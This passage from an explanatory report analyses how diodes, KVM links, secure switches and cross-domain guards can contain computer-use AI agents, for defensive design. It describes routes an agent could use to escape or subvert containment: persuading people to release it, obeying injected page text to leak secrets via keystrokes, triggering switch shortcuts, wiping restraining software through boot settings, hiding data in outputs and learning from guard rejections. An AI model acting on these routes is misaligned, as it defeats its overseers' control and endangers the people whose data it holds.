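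With a diode in each direction, the agent can book the flight if proxies at each end turn the two links into a connection a browser can use. All four harms then become possible again. The agent can buy the wrong ticket, type private data into a form or obey hidden text on the page, and any of these can lead it to damage files in the zone. A strict format doesn't help with an ordinary website, because pages can contain almost anything and forms often accept free text.

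The operator could instead put a booking program outside the zone. It would accept only a departure airport, an arrival airport, a date and a maximum price, and send back a numbered list of flights. The agent would reply with a number, and a person would approve the payment. This is much safer, but the agent would no longer operate the website, and most of the safety would come from the booking program and the person, not from the diodes.

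### Early proposals for confining AI

Researchers discussed restricting outputs long before computer-use agents existed, mostly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that would match or exceed human abilities across most tasks. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, a 2018 review of AGI containment, describes the purpose of confinement, or "boxing", as controlling what passes into and out of the AI's interactions with people. These proposals therefore address many of the same questions as diode placement, though they rely more on argument than experiment.

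Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, set out to define the AI confinement problem and proposed a protocol that might delay harm from a very powerful AI while people benefited from it. According to Babcock and colleagues, the proposals included a scale of communication levels, based on how much information the AI may exchange, and a set of "safe questions". Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this narrow design presents considerable difficulties. An oracle needs two diodes, one for incoming questions and one for outgoing answers.

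The main worry in this work was that the AI might persuade someone to release it. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, gives examples of what an AI might try, such as claiming that it needs outside resources to cure all diseases. In informal experiments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. Babcock and colleagues cite these experiments as a reason to think the human side of containment is difficult. Any outward link that ends with a person reading the output has this weakness, because neither a diode nor a virus scanner can filter out dishonest arguments.

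Babcock and colleagues sort containment methods by the burden they impose. Heavy containment is meant to hold a superintelligent AI, however much usefulness is lost. One example, taken from Yampolskiy, limits the AI's output to a small number of yes/no answers and shuffles them securely before anyone sees them. Twenty such answers contain at most 20 bits, which is far too little for a persuasive argument. Medium containment adds a modest burden that a responsible developer might accept, and specialised hardware is among the examples. Light containment includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. By this measure, a pair of diodes with a checker would probably be medium containment, while a single inward diode is closer to heavy because it stops the results of the work from getting out.

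They also recommend restricting what the AI learns. Personal details about its developers, books on negotiation and manuals for the software that contains it could all help it escape. An inward diode would let all of these through, so somebody has to choose what to send.

Babcock and colleagues quote Ray Kurzweil's view that "intelligence is inherently impossible to control" and Vernor Vinge's that confinement is impractical in the long run. They agree that containment is not a lasting solution, but recommend it for testing an AI while its developers work on other ways to make it safe.

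*On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects further objections, including David Chalmers's view that a system that leaked no information at all would be "impossible, or at least pointless". "Pointless" is a fair description of the invoice task behind an inward diode, because the company never receives its table, but it is less fair where the user works inside the zone.

Alfonseca and colleagues raise a more technical objection, and *On Controllability of AI* reproduces part of their proof. They argue that containing an AI requires a way to decide whether running a program on given data will harm humans, and that no procedure can decide this for every program. Such a procedure would have to work on a program that runs a second program to the end and then does something harmful. Predicting the harm would mean predicting whether the second program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved is impossible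 in general.

*On Controllability of AI* notes that the result holds only for arbitrary programs. It also matters little for a diode, which blocks data in one direction without predicting anything. It is more relevant to a checker that has to judge whether a program leaving the zone is safe to run, but the checker can refuse all programs and accept only category numbers.

The objection that has held up best is about competition. *Superintelligence 13*, a blog post on ways to limit an AI's capabilities, argues that if confinement makes an AI less useful, a less careful developer's unconfined AI may overtake it, so confinement mainly delays the problem. The post adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a confined AI might be almost as useful or might help people reach a more stable situation. Babcock and colleagues also expect competition to rule out heavy containment, and warn that researchers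 may break a security measure to get around its limitations. The strength of the objection depends on the task, since an outward diode barely limits the invoice sorter but makes the flight booker useless.

### Network boundaries in the SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft, is the most detailed current proposal for protecting advanced AI systems. A 2024 RAND report introduced the term Security Level 5 for security that could plausibly defeat the most important operations of the world's most capable state attackers. The draft assumes that such an operation might have a budget of up to $1 billion. It covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and is intended mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research.

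The draft does not require one-way links. It mentions them only in a passage quoted from NIST's catalogue of security controls, which includes hardware that enforces one-way flow among several possible ways to control the movement of information. Its own network requirements are as follows:

- The network for developing, training and internally using the protected models has no external connections. It may span several sites, joined by encrypted links with at least two encryption devices from different suppliers.
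- Machines with direct access to the weights are in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of that network, each in a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.
- Data from outside first enters a physically separate staging area. It can move to the internal systems only after screening, and people review items that the automated tools have flagged.

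The connection to a Weight Enclave is two-way, because code has to enter and the model's answers have to leave, so it resembles a pair of diodes with a rate limit more than a single diode. Thiergart and colleagues intend the limit to prevent theft of the weights even if every other measure fails and nobody notices the attempt. They assume the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and say other controls are necessary where this is not true. To save capacity, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining results before sending them. They have not yet chosen specific limits. As an illustration, the weights of a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 93 days to leave at 1 megabit per second.

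Thiergart and colleagues are less confident in the draft about data coming in. They say the best available methods for detecting content meant to manipulate an AI are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A diode between the staging area and the internal network would be compatible with their requirements. It would stop secrets from leaving by that route but would not stop a prompt injection.

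They also count as a kind of insider threat a misaligned AI that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out. Many of the defences against foreign states would also work against such an AI, but this version contains no measures designed specifically for it.

An agent on such a network could sort the invoices once they had passed screening but could not book a flight. AI models run experiments in restricted physical or virtual machines outside the Weight Enclaves, so a computer-use agent would probably be split the same way, with its model inside an enclave and the computer it operates outside. The outbound limit suits this arrangement because screenshots, which are large, would enter the enclave, and only clicks and keystrokes would have to leave it.

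## Operating a computer through keyboard, mouse and video links

An AI agent can operate a computer as a person does, sending keystrokes and mouse movements over one cable and receiving video over another. The model host uses a device that emulates a keyboard and mouse and captures the computer's video output. This setup, called KVM (keyboard, video and mouse) emulation, requires neither remote-control software on the operated computer nor a network connection between it and the model host.

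### One click, step by step

Suppose the agent is booking a flight and has to press the website's search button:

1. The model, which has the latest picture of the screen, replies with a click at a pair of coordinates.
2. The agent program on the model host passes the click to the KVM device.
3. The device produces the short messages that a USB mouse would send, first moving the pointer and then pressing and releasing the button.
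4. The operated computer treats these messages as coming from a real mouse. The browser starts the search and redraws the page.
5. The computer sends the new picture out through its video port, as it would to a monitor.
6. A capture card, which turns a video signal into digital images, gives the picture to the agent program, and the model uses it to choose the next action.

The agent can tell whether a click worked only from the video image. AidenAI, which develops a KVM device for agents, lists this among its unsolved problems because a loading screen can mislead the agent about whether an action succeeded.

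With ordinary remote-desktop software, both machines run programs that exchange complicated messages, and a flaw in either program could let one machine attack the other. KVM emulation improves security by removing this exchange. Malicious software on the operated computer can in principle influence the model host only by changing the picture, while the model host can influence the operated computer only by typing and clicking. Real devices vary widely in how close they come to this ideal.

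### Devices built for agents

*AgentKVM*, an open-source command-line tool by the developer iamtwz, is the simplest of the current products and is still at a very early stage. It has separate commands for taking a screenshot, moving the mouse and typing. It captures the screen over HDMI and sends input over USB.

Sipeed, a Chinese hardware company, markets its palm-sized device as the first "AI-native" KVM. *Sipeed's New KVM Wants AI Agents to See and Control Your Screen* (Prakash, 2026) gives its regular price as $89 and lists Claude Code and Codex among the compatible agents. The device exposes its functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use outside tools. *MCP Feature* (Liang, 2026), Sipeed's guide for agent users, explains that the AI tool connects to the KVM and never directly to the controlled computer.

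Sipeed's *NanoKVM Go* describes a device that connects to the operated computer through a single USB-C cable, which carries video, keyboard and mouse signals, two-way audio, a virtual USB drive and a virtual network interface. The device sends video to the controlling side over Wi-Fi, with a typical delay of about 60 milliseconds at 1080p and 100 milliseconds at 4K. It also has built-in software for access from outside the local network.

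AidenAI's device, Aiden, is a small board that controls phones. It captures the screen through an HDMI connection and runs the agent loop itself, without a cloud service. The phone detects only a keyboard and a mouse.

None of the three developers presents its product as a one-way device. The hardware does make the picture travel in one direction, because the image wires in a video cable have a transmitter at the computer and a receiver at the display. Keyboard and mouse data normally travel the other way, but over USB, where both ends can transmit, so their direction is only a convention about how these devices behave.

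The extra functions of the NanoKVM-Go are two-way by design. Its virtual network interface could carry any kind of data between the operated computer and the KVM device, which is on the model host's network. An operator who wants isolation would have to give up that interface, and turning it off in the settings would be a software control. Sipeed's older NanoKVM Cube separates the main flows. In that device's version of Sipeed's *MCP Feature*, video leaves the operated computer over HDMI and input arrives over a separate USB cable.

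### Return signals in USB and video cables

Even a plain keyboard needs a two-way connection. On USB, the computer starts every exchange, so a keyboard can't send a keystroke until the computer requests it. When someone plugs the keyboard in, the two devices first agree on communication and power settings, a process called enumeration. The computer also sends commands to turn the Caps Lock light on and off. Video cables carry return signals too, including a description of the display that the computer reads before choosing a resolution.

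Government offices worried about these signals long before anyone built computer-use agents. An official might have one computer for secret work and another for the internet, and share one keyboard and monitor between them through a KVM switch. Secure KVM switches are designed to stop the secret computer from storing data in the keyboard that the internet computer might read after the official switches over.

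The requirements come from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a US government programme for evaluating commercial security products. The *Protection Profile for Peripheral Sharing Device* (2019) sets the general rules, and separate modules cover each type of peripheral. The profile also covers an "isolator", which provides the same protection between one set of peripherals and a single computer. An isolator is the closest match to an agent's set-up, with the model host in place of the keyboard and monitor.

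The main technique is emulation, in which the switch acts as a computer to the keyboard and as a keyboard to the computer. Each completes its two-way exchange with the switch, so the keyboard and computer never communicate directly. Only keystrokes and mouse data pass between the two sides of the switch. NIAP's *PP-Module for Keyboard/Mouse Devices* (2019) requires this flow to be one-way, from the keyboard to the selected computer. One manufacturer's *8 and 16-PORT SECURE KVM USER MANUAL* describes optical diodes inside the switch that enforce the direction in hardware.

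The rules for the return signals, including those in NIAP's *PP-Module for Video/Display Devices* (2019), are as follows:

| Signal | Ordinary purpose | Rule for a secure switch |
|---|---|---|
| USB set-up messages | Computer and device agree on how to communicate | The switch poses as the keyboard and mouse and answers the computer itself |
| Keyboard lock lights | The computer turns the Caps Lock, Num Lock and Scroll Lock lights on or off | Nothing reaches the keyboard, though the switch may show the lights itself |
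| Display identification data (EDID) | The display lists the resolutions it supports | The switch reads the list once at start-up, and computers cannot write to it |
| Hot-plug detection | The display signals that it is connected | Allowed, from display to computer only |
| Link training | Two DisplayPort devices agree on how to send the picture reliably | Allowed |
| Control commands (MCCS and CEC) | The computer adjusts the display, or one device controls another | Blocked |
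| Copy protection (HDCP) | The computer and display authenticate each other | Blocked |
| Audio return and Ethernet over HDMI | The video cable also carries sound or network data | Blocked |

DisplayPort, another common video connection, can carry data other than video, so the switch has to convert the signal to HDMI internally and may convert it back at the output. The video path is still not perfectly one-way, because the agent's capture card takes the place of the display, and hot-plug signals and identification data could pass from the model host's side to the operated computer. Reading the identification data only at start-up prevents later changes to it from carrying a message.

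Identification data can also reveal the equipment. MITRE ATT&CK's *Remote Access Tools* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that a KVM device called TinyPilot includes its own name in both its USB and its display data by default. Software on the operated computer could use such a name to detect that the computer is under remote control.

### How evaluators test a secure switch

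The one-way requirement is easy to test from outside the switch. In NIAP's *Supporting Document Mandatory Technical Document PP-Module for Keyboard/Mouse Devices* (2019), evaluators plug a gaming mouse with programmable lights directly into a computer and confirm that software there can change the lights. They then connect the mouse through the switch and try again. The lights must not change, and a USB traffic recorder must capture nothing while the mouse is still. Evaluators repeat the test with a keyboard's lock lights. To check whether the switch emulates a keyboard and mouse, they unplug the real ones and see whether the computer still detects a pair.

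A secure switch must reject most other USB equipment, including storage drives, cameras and wireless network adapters. If a device combines a keyboard with other functions, the switch may accept only the keyboard or refuse the whole device. An isolator between a KVM device and the operated computer should therefore block a virtual drive or network interface, whatever the KVM device's settings.

The NanoKVM-Go would be hard to use this way because everything shares one cable. NIAP's rules allow video over USB-C but prohibit connecting a USB-C display to a keyboard port, or a keyboard to the display's port. A device with separate video and USB cables would be easier to fit behind an isolator. The rules also ban wireless connections on the switch itself. Manufacturers still make new switches to these requirements. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Certified secure switch for cyber security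 in trusted computing networking* (2026) reports a range StarTech.com introduced in February.

Using a certified switch with an agent would still be outside the switch's intended use. NIAP authorises only a display on the video output, but the agent's setup has a capture card there, which feeds the video into another computer. The card might work well, because the switch detects it as a monitor, but the standard tests don't cover what happens beyond the card.

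NIAP bans keyboard shortcuts for switching between computers, and evaluators try nine common ones to make sure that none works. However, a switch may let the user change computers by moving the pointer across the edge of the screen while pressing a particular key. That combination guards against accidental switching, but an agent that controls both the mouse and the keyboard could perform it deliberately. A physical button out of the agent's reach is safer.

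The standard also has a limit that applies whichever switch is chosen. NIAP's keyboard module includes an optional rule against devices that first identify as a keyboard and then switch to another device type. According to the module, this rule cannot stop a malicious device that stays within the authorised class. An agent's emulated keyboard belongs to that class, so the switch passes on its keystrokes whether they are useful or harmful.

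### The Starlight Interactive Link

The agent loop has a close precedent in Australia's Starlight Interactive Link, which let people on a secret network use the internet. In 1996, DST Group described it as an add-on that let users of ordinary workstations have windows of different security levels on the same screen.

A patent filed that year, *Method and means for interconnecting different security level networks*, explains the design. The keyboard plugs into a trusted switch, which normally sends keystrokes to the user's workstation on the secret network. When the user wants to use the internet, the switch sends the keystrokes to a computer on the public network instead. That computer runs the browser and sends its display through a data diode to a window on the workstation. A model host likewise sends input to the computer it operates and receives pictures of its display.

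The switch has three working states:

- **Idle:** Keystrokes go only to the secret network.
- **Pending:** Software on the workstation has asked for a connection to the public network, perhaps because the user moved the pointer into the public window. A lamp flashes, but keystrokes still go to the secret network.
- **Active:** The user has pressed a physical "accept" button. The lamp stays lit, and keystrokes go to the public network until the request ends.

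The inventors included the lamp and button because they did not trust the workstation's software. A malicious program could request a connection while the user was typing a secret document. The program could make the lamp flash but could not press the button, so a careful user would notice before anything leaked.

The inventors also recommended clearing the keyboard's memory before the switch changed over, because a keyboard might store secret keystrokes and release them afterwards. Route Fifty's review of the commercial product, *Network security's one-way data street* (2005), raised a similar concern that a few characters might reach the public network if the switch changed while someone was typing, although the reviewers could not make this happen in their laboratory.

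Another problem was that many programs with windows request information from the display system and wait for a reply, which the diode would block. The patent solves this with an imitation display system on the public side. It receives the same keystrokes and mouse movements as the real one, so it stays in the same state and can reply to the program locally. A capture card largely avoids this problem, because the operated computer draws its own screen and sends out finished pictures.

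The two halves of the product had different levels of assurance. According to Route Fifty, the diode was certified to EAL7 and the keyboard switch to the lower EAL5+. NIAP's *Validation Report Tenix Datagate, Inc. Interactive Link Data Diode Device Version 2.1* (2005), the official report on the higher certificate, likewise names only the diode. The mathematical proofs and the most demanding tests therefore applied to the path into the secret network, while the path out depended on the switch and the person at the keyboard. BAE Systems still sells the product line as *ILink*.

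### When a computer does the typing

The patent's secrecy guarantee is that the only information that can reach the public network is what somebody has "typed directly onto the keyboard" while the lamp is lit. The patent assumes that this person is trustworthy. Even malicious software on the secret network cannot press the keys, so secrets can cross only if the user reads them and types them, either by choice or because they were tricked.

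Suppose an agent replaces the user. It runs on the secret network, reads a confidential contract and has to look up the supplier in a public company register. A human would type only the supplier's name. The agent may do the same, but a page in the register could contain hidden instructions to enter the contract price in the search box. If the agent follows them, the price leaves as ordinary keystrokes, even though the diode is working perfectly and the lamp is correctly lit.

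Rushby's purging test shows the difference. The patent also allows a version in which the user requests the connection with a hand-operated switch. In that version, deleting everything the secret network's software did would not change what the public network receives, as long as the person typed and used the switch in the same way. In the version with the accept button, the workstation's software makes the request, so it can affect when keystrokes get through but not what they contain. When an agent does the typing, the keystrokes are themselves actions of software on the secret network. Deleting that software's actions removes the keystrokes and changes what the public network receives, so even the hand-operated version fails the test.

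The lamp and the accept button don't help much either. They were meant to stop an honest user from typing into the wrong window by mistake, but a hijacked agent would do so deliberately. If the agent's program could also press the button, the button would provide no check at all. A person could press it instead, but would then have to watch everything the agent typed until the connection closed. A trusted record of all outgoing data, as suggested in the patent, would help investigators reconstruct a leak but would not prevent one.

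Modern secure switches rest on the same assumption. NIAP's profile defines a user as a person, or "a process or mechanism" acting for one, so an agent could count as a user. But the profile also assumes that users can be trusted to follow all guidance. A switch that keeps two computers apart can't stop a user from reading something on one and typing it into the other. Most offices accept this risk with a vetted employee, but they have much less reason to accept it with an agent that reads untrusted web pages.

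One remedy is to keep secrets off the model host. An agent that has never read a contract can't type out its price, but it also can't do work that requires the contract. If the model host also runs the model, the weights get some protection because typing is slow. Another remedy is to inspect the keystrokes before they leave, but the operator then depends on software again.

If the secrets are on the operated computer, they leak toward the model host instead. Every screenshot sends whatever is on the screen there, and then on to a remote service if the model runs elsewhere. A one-way video cable does not prevent this, because the secrets travel in the direction it allows. The cable does stop the model host from sending data back through it, but the agent can already enter any input through the keyboard link.

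The arrangement works best where neither flow carries much secret information and the main danger is malicious software. For example, an agent might browse untrusted websites on a disposable computer. If a site infects the computer, the malware has no network path to the model host. It could still display text that hijacks the model, or exploit a flaw in the capture card or the software that processes its images. AidenAI lists prompt injection through the screen among its unsolved problems.

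### Weak points of network-connected KVM devices

Many KVM devices connect to the controlling machine over an ordinary network, and these have become very cheap. *Risks of OOB Access via IP KVM Devices* (Ullrich, 2026), an article from the SANS security training organisation, traces the fall in price from several hundred dollars for server equipment to $30 for a bare NanoKVM. *I tested every IP KVM in my Homelab* (Geerling, 2026) lists more than a dozen products, mostly between $60 and $400.

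These devices are small computers. The NanoKVM runs a reduced version of Linux, and similar products include a web server and software for remote access. Anyone who takes over such a device can see the screen, record every keystroke and type commands. The device therefore belongs to the trusted computing base, along with its operating system and whatever delivers its updates. Replacing a remote-desktop program with one of these products may move the vulnerable software to another device without reducing the amount of it.

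Ullrich describes several recurring problems:

- **Updates:** The NanoKVM downloads new firmware from the manufacturer's servers and reports some system information when it does so. Critics have alleged that its update process is insecure, which Ullrich calls very common in consumer devices.
- **Login protection:** PiKVM, an older product, supports one-time passwords as a second check. When Ullrich wrote, the NanoKVM's developers still had this on their list of things to do.
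- **Encryption:** The NanoKVM's manual warns that it can't deliver its full video rate over an encrypted connection, which gives owners a reason to turn encryption off.
- **Records:** Many devices keep no adequate log of who has used them and send no alerts.

Some critics have accused Sipeed of installing backdoors. Ullrich does not take a side but advises people never to use equipment from a manufacturer they distrust. The NanoKVM also contains an undisclosed microphone. Ullrich and Geerling both offer an innocent explanation, that Sipeed built the product around an existing board that had one. But an undisclosed sensor is still a serious flaw in an isolation device, because it can pick up information that neither the video nor the keyboard connection carries.

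Agent features add risks. Liang's guide tells Linux users of one AI tool to turn off the check that confirms the KVM device is genuine, but only on a trusted local network. Without the check, another machine on the network could impersonate the device and show the agent false images. The setting applies to the AI tool's entire process, so it could also weaken the tool's other encrypted connections, including the one to a remote model.

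The more expensive NanoKVM-Go+ can build a searchable history of the operated computer's screen. It stores up to 180 days of history on the device, according to Prakash, and the owner has to turn the feature on. An agent could use the history as a memory between tasks. The history would also contain a copy of any password or message that had been on the screen, and the operated computer's own protections would not cover that copy.

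Attackers also use KVM devices. MITRE ATT&CK warns that they can give an intruder control of a computer while bypassing its security software, and advises organisations to block them where they aren't needed. Geerling received a visit from the FBI because North Korean operatives had apparently sent NanoKVMs, which were cheap and inconspicuous, to people in the United States to gain access to corporate networks. An agent's operator faces the same difficulty as those companies, because keystrokes from a KVM device look much like an employee's to the computer.

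Ullrich recommends keeping the devices off the public internet, and Geerling advises owners to install updates and restrict each device with a firewall. A simpler precaution for an agent is a KVM device with no network connection. Geerling tested several that plug directly into the controlling computer, including the $25 DezKVM-Go, which combines an HDMI-to-USB adapter with generic USB chips. Such a device has far less software to attack but, unlike a secure switch, it doesn't enforce one-way flow.

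### Everything a seated user could do

A good KVM link with a certified isolator prevents attacks between the model host and the operated computer through a shared network or remote-control program. It does not limit what the agent does with the keyboard. In an example in Liang's guide, the agent opens a terminal (a window for typing commands) and checks the computer's network settings. It could use the same window to delete files. An agent that has not been given a command-line tool can therefore open one on the screen, and it can type out and run a program in the same way.

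In some respects, the link gives an agent more power than software would. A remote-desktop program needs a running operating system, but a KVM device works before the system has started. Sipeed advertises that the NanoKVM-Go can be used to change start-up settings and install a new operating system from its virtual drive. An optional attachment can press the computer's physical power button. These functions help repair a broken machine, but they could also let a misbehaving agent remove the software meant to restrain it.

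NIAP's profile states that a secure switch does not control what users do on the computers they are allowed to reach. Those computers, or their networks, have to check who the user is and limit access. Ullrich similarly advises owners to set up a login and an automatic screen lock, as if the machine were in an office. For an agent, this means an account without administrator rights and a password on the start-up settings. Both are software controls on the operated computer, and the agent can attack them from the keyboard.

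The operated computer's own internet connection also remains open unless the operator restricts it. The flight booking that a single diode made impossible works over a KVM link because the browser on the operated computer has an ordinary two-way connection to the airline. The agent can also use that internet connection to leak data or harm outside systems, but disconnecting it would prevent the booking too.

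## Cross-domain solutions and the inspection of what crosses

A cross-domain solution moves data between networks with different levels of trust under enforced rules. Unlike a diode or a KVM link, it has a component, called a guard, that inspects the data's contents and decides whether the data may pass. The checker between two diodes in the invoice example was a simple guard.

### Access, transfer and multilevel systems

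The Australian Signals Directorate, an electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, describes connections between security domains in its guide *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019). Each domain belongs to one organisation and follows one security policy. When two domains connect, the more trusted one is called the "high side" and the other the "low side".

A transfer solution moves files or messages from one domain to another. A one-way version usually has a data diode with processing equipment around it. A two-way version should have a physically separate path for each direction, commonly using a pair of diodes, with different filters on each path. *Birds of a Feather* (Bachicha, 2022), a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, also counts carrying data between networks by hand as a transfer method.

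An access solution lets someone use several domains from one device. Only the user's input and the picture of each desktop cross between domains, so the user can't move files. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, current products rely heavily on secure operating-system kernels and a specialised hypervisor, so they share some of the weaknesses of virtual machines.

In one form of access, called browsing down, a user on the high side views a low-side desktop, as with the Starlight Interactive Link. Browsing up is the reverse, and the agency warns against ever using it to reach classified systems from an untrusted device. The device could copy secrets from the display and inject commands into the high-side system.

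The same distinction applies to agents. An agent that runs on a protected model host and controls a disposable web browser is browsing down. A remote service that controls a computer holding confidential files is browsing up, and the computer's owner has to trust the service with everything on the screen. Many everyday uses of computer-use agents involve browsing up, although the files are rarely classified.

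A multilevel system keeps data of different secrecy levels in one place, labels every item and shows each user only what their clearance allows. The labels must remain correct for as long as the data exists, which makes these systems complex and hard to verify. According to the Australian guide, last updated in 2021, Australia had no authorised multilevel systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's current rules, in *Gateways* (2026), define only access and transfer solutions, while New Zealand's GCSB still lists multilevel systems as a third type.

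An agent would make the labels harder to manage. Suppose it reads one secret file and ten public ones, then writes a summary. Nobody can tell from the summary alone whether the secret file influenced it, so the Bell–LaPadula rule would require a secret label even if the summary contained only public facts.

### One invoice through a transfer

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice as a Word document, and the agent that will sort it works in a closed zone. An import that follows the Australian guidance might go like this:

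1. **End the connection.** A proxy on the low side receives the file and closes the network connection, the same protocol break that diodes use.
2. **Identify the file.** The guard checks that the file really is a Word document and that its rules permit this type. It unpacks archives, decrypts encrypted files and runs several virus scanners. It blocks anything it can't inspect.
3. **Simplify it.** The guard extracts the supplier, invoice number, date, amount and description. It discards the rest, including the layout and any macros, which are small programs stored inside documents.
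4. **Check it against a schema.** A schema is an exact description of valid data. This one might require a real calendar date, an amount below $1 million and a description of at most 100 letters, digits and spaces.
5. **Rebuild it.** The guard writes a new file from the values that passed. The original never enters the zone.
6. **Review it if necessary.** If a check finds something suspicious, the guard holds the file until a person approves or rejects it.
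7. **Send it.** The new file crosses a diode to a proxy on the high side, and a log records the transfer.

The security industry calls taking a file apart and rebuilding a clean version "content disarm and reconstruction". Its main advantage over virus scanning is that the guard doesn't have to recognise an attack. Because it removes every macro, it also removes malicious ones that nobody has seen before. Smooks (2021), an open-source data-processing project, gives a similar example for military image files, in which a filter unpacks each file, checks the contents and repacks them, and sets failures aside for a person.

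Rebuilding is less effective against prompt injection. If the supplier's name must match a list of known suppliers, the description is the only field with much room for an instruction to the agent. The operator could drop the description, but the agent needs it to choose a spending category.

Exports need different checks, because the main concern is secrets leaving. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) call for a "trustworthy source" to review, authorise and digitally sign all data leaving SECRET and TOP SECRET systems. The source may be a person or a system, but the organisation's chief information security officer must first verify and authorise it. An automated guard could therefore approve an agent's output without a person reading each file.

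### What official guidance requires

The main US programme is "Raise the Bar", run by an office of the National Security Agency. According to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the programme covers all cross-domain solutions that protect US classified information and all those sold for export. Green Hills Software, a supplier of secure operating systems, dates the first standards to 2018 and says a White House memorandum of January 2022 required agencies to report their progress towards meeting them. A presentation by De Silva lists version 4.1 of the design requirements, from July 2022. The office also oversees product testing and, according to Bachicha, publishes a list of compliant products.

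Australia publishes its rules in more detail. The Australian Signals Directorate requires a cross-domain solution wherever a SECRET or TOP SECRET network connects to a different security domain. The solution must have:

- isolated paths for data going up and data going down, with independent security functions on each
- a protocol break at every network layer
- content filters that have passed rigorous security testing
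- central logs, with a sample of transfer events checked against policy at least every three months.

Any diode that controls a one-way connection to one of these networks must also pass a high-assurance evaluation.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) introduced a new model of cross-domain security in *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), which states that such security is "not just a single appliance" between two networks. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the model as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones. For new designs, the model largely replaces 13 older principles, although the NCSC will keep using them in its assurance work for now. Those principles, listed in Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), include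 protection against protocol attacks, malicious content and unauthorised export.

Organisations choose from the security controls in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. Besides one-way hardware, these include human review, conversion to a standard internal format, and redundant filters that work independently.

None of this guidance treats a diode as sufficient for a connection that must carry complex data. The Australian Signals Directorate contrasts cross-domain security with installing a diode without further enforcement.

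### Numbers, text, code and screenshots

How well a guard can inspect an agent's output depends on what the agent produces. Structured records are the easiest to inspect. In the invoice task, for example, the agent produces a list of 500 category numbers, and the guard checks that the list has exactly 500 entries, each a whole number from 1 to 16. A list that passes this check cannot contain a virus or an instruction. The designer knows what all 16 values mean and can make sure that the receiving program handles each one safely.

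The guard still can't check whether the categories are correct. If category 7 triggers an automatic payment, an incorrect 7 would pass the guard and could cost the company money. The choice of numbers could also encode a small amount of hidden data.

Free text is much harder to inspect. Even if the schema allows only lower-case letters and spaces, a 200-character summary has about 10^286 possible versions, so no designer can consider them all in advance. A guard can limit the length and search for forbidden words, but an agent can describe a secret without using any of them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that keyword filtering alone won't stop deliberate theft. There are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside valid data, so a cross-domain solution that handles complex data can reduce such leaks but is unlikely to eliminate them.

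Another program could paraphrase the summary before release. This might destroy a message hidden in the agent's choice of words, but it would not correct false statements. The paraphrasing program would probably be a language model too, and text written to manipulate one model might also manipulate the other.

If the summary goes to another agent, it may contain a prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) states that AI agents should treat external content as untrusted, even after filters have validated and cleaned it, and that the content must not be able to override the agent's instructions, permissions or requirements for human approval. The rule is sensible because a filter that can remove a macro still can't make the text trustworthy. It is also difficult to enforce because models don't reliably separate instructions from the content they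 process, which is why prompt injection works.

A guard can check a script's syntax, remove its comments and standardise its layout, but the script will still do whatever the agent wrote it to do. Rebuilding makes a document safer by discarding its active parts, which does not work for source code because almost all of it is active.

Australian rules call for guards to run imported programs in a sandbox and watch for suspicious behaviour. This catches some malicious programs, but one that runs its malicious code only on a certain date would pass on any other day. A safer design lets the agent choose from a list of approved functions and supply a few numbers, though the agent can then do only what somebody has already programmed.

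When code has to cross, ordinary software review still applies. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* reports that Australia's software development controls now explicitly cover both human developers and AI systems that write code.

A guard can decode a screenshot into pixels and write a new image file, which removes hidden metadata and any malformed data meant to exploit an image viewer. The picture may still show a confidential contract or contain an instruction to a model. Software can read the visible words, but slight changes in colour can hide other text. Reducing the resolution and the number of colours leaves less room for hidden data, but the agent may then be unable to read small text.

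A click is only a pair of numbers, and a guard can easily confirm that they match one of the roughly 2 million positions on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. But the guard would have to understand the screen to judge what the click would do, because the same position may be over "Cancel" on one page and "Delete all" on the next.

A number from a fixed list is therefore easy to check only if its meaning is also fixed. This favours placing the guard around the whole task rather than inside the agent loop. A guard between the model host and the operated computer has to interpret a stream of screenshots and clicks, while a guard at the edge of a closed zone may only have to check the finished list of categories.

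### People as filters

When software can't judge a file, a person usually inspects it. The Australian Signals Directorate considers manual inspection particularly important for multimedia and other content-rich files, where an automated system may miss something. A knowledgeable reviewer may notice that a summary reveals a secret without naming it, or that a script does more than its author was asked to do.

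The Australian *Fundamentals* guide warns that human reviewers are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and get worse as the material becomes longer or arrives more often. A review system therefore has to reveal hidden content, such as metadata or text that matches the background colour, and the reviewer has to know the subject well enough to recognise what is sensitive.

Agents can produce more than people can read. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 720 actions an hour. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each could check only one in six, even without breaks. The updated Australian rules therefore call for human approval only before sensitive or high-impact actions. This is more practical, but somebody has to identify those actions in advance.

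The value of a review depends partly on what happens after the reviewer catches a harmful file. Suppose a reviewer misses one harmful file in ten, with each miss independent of the others. An agent that submits 20 harmful files has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. If the operator stops the agent as soon as the reviewer catches a file, the chance falls to 10%, because the agent succeeds only if the reviewer misses the first file.

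The agent may also learn from rejections. The *Fundamentals* guide advises giving users no security-related feedback on failed transfers, because explanations could help an attacker get past the guard. But under this rule, an honest agent whose file failed because of a misplaced comma would not know what to fix. One compromise is to send the explanation to a human supervisor, who decides what to tell the agent.

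### The guard as a target

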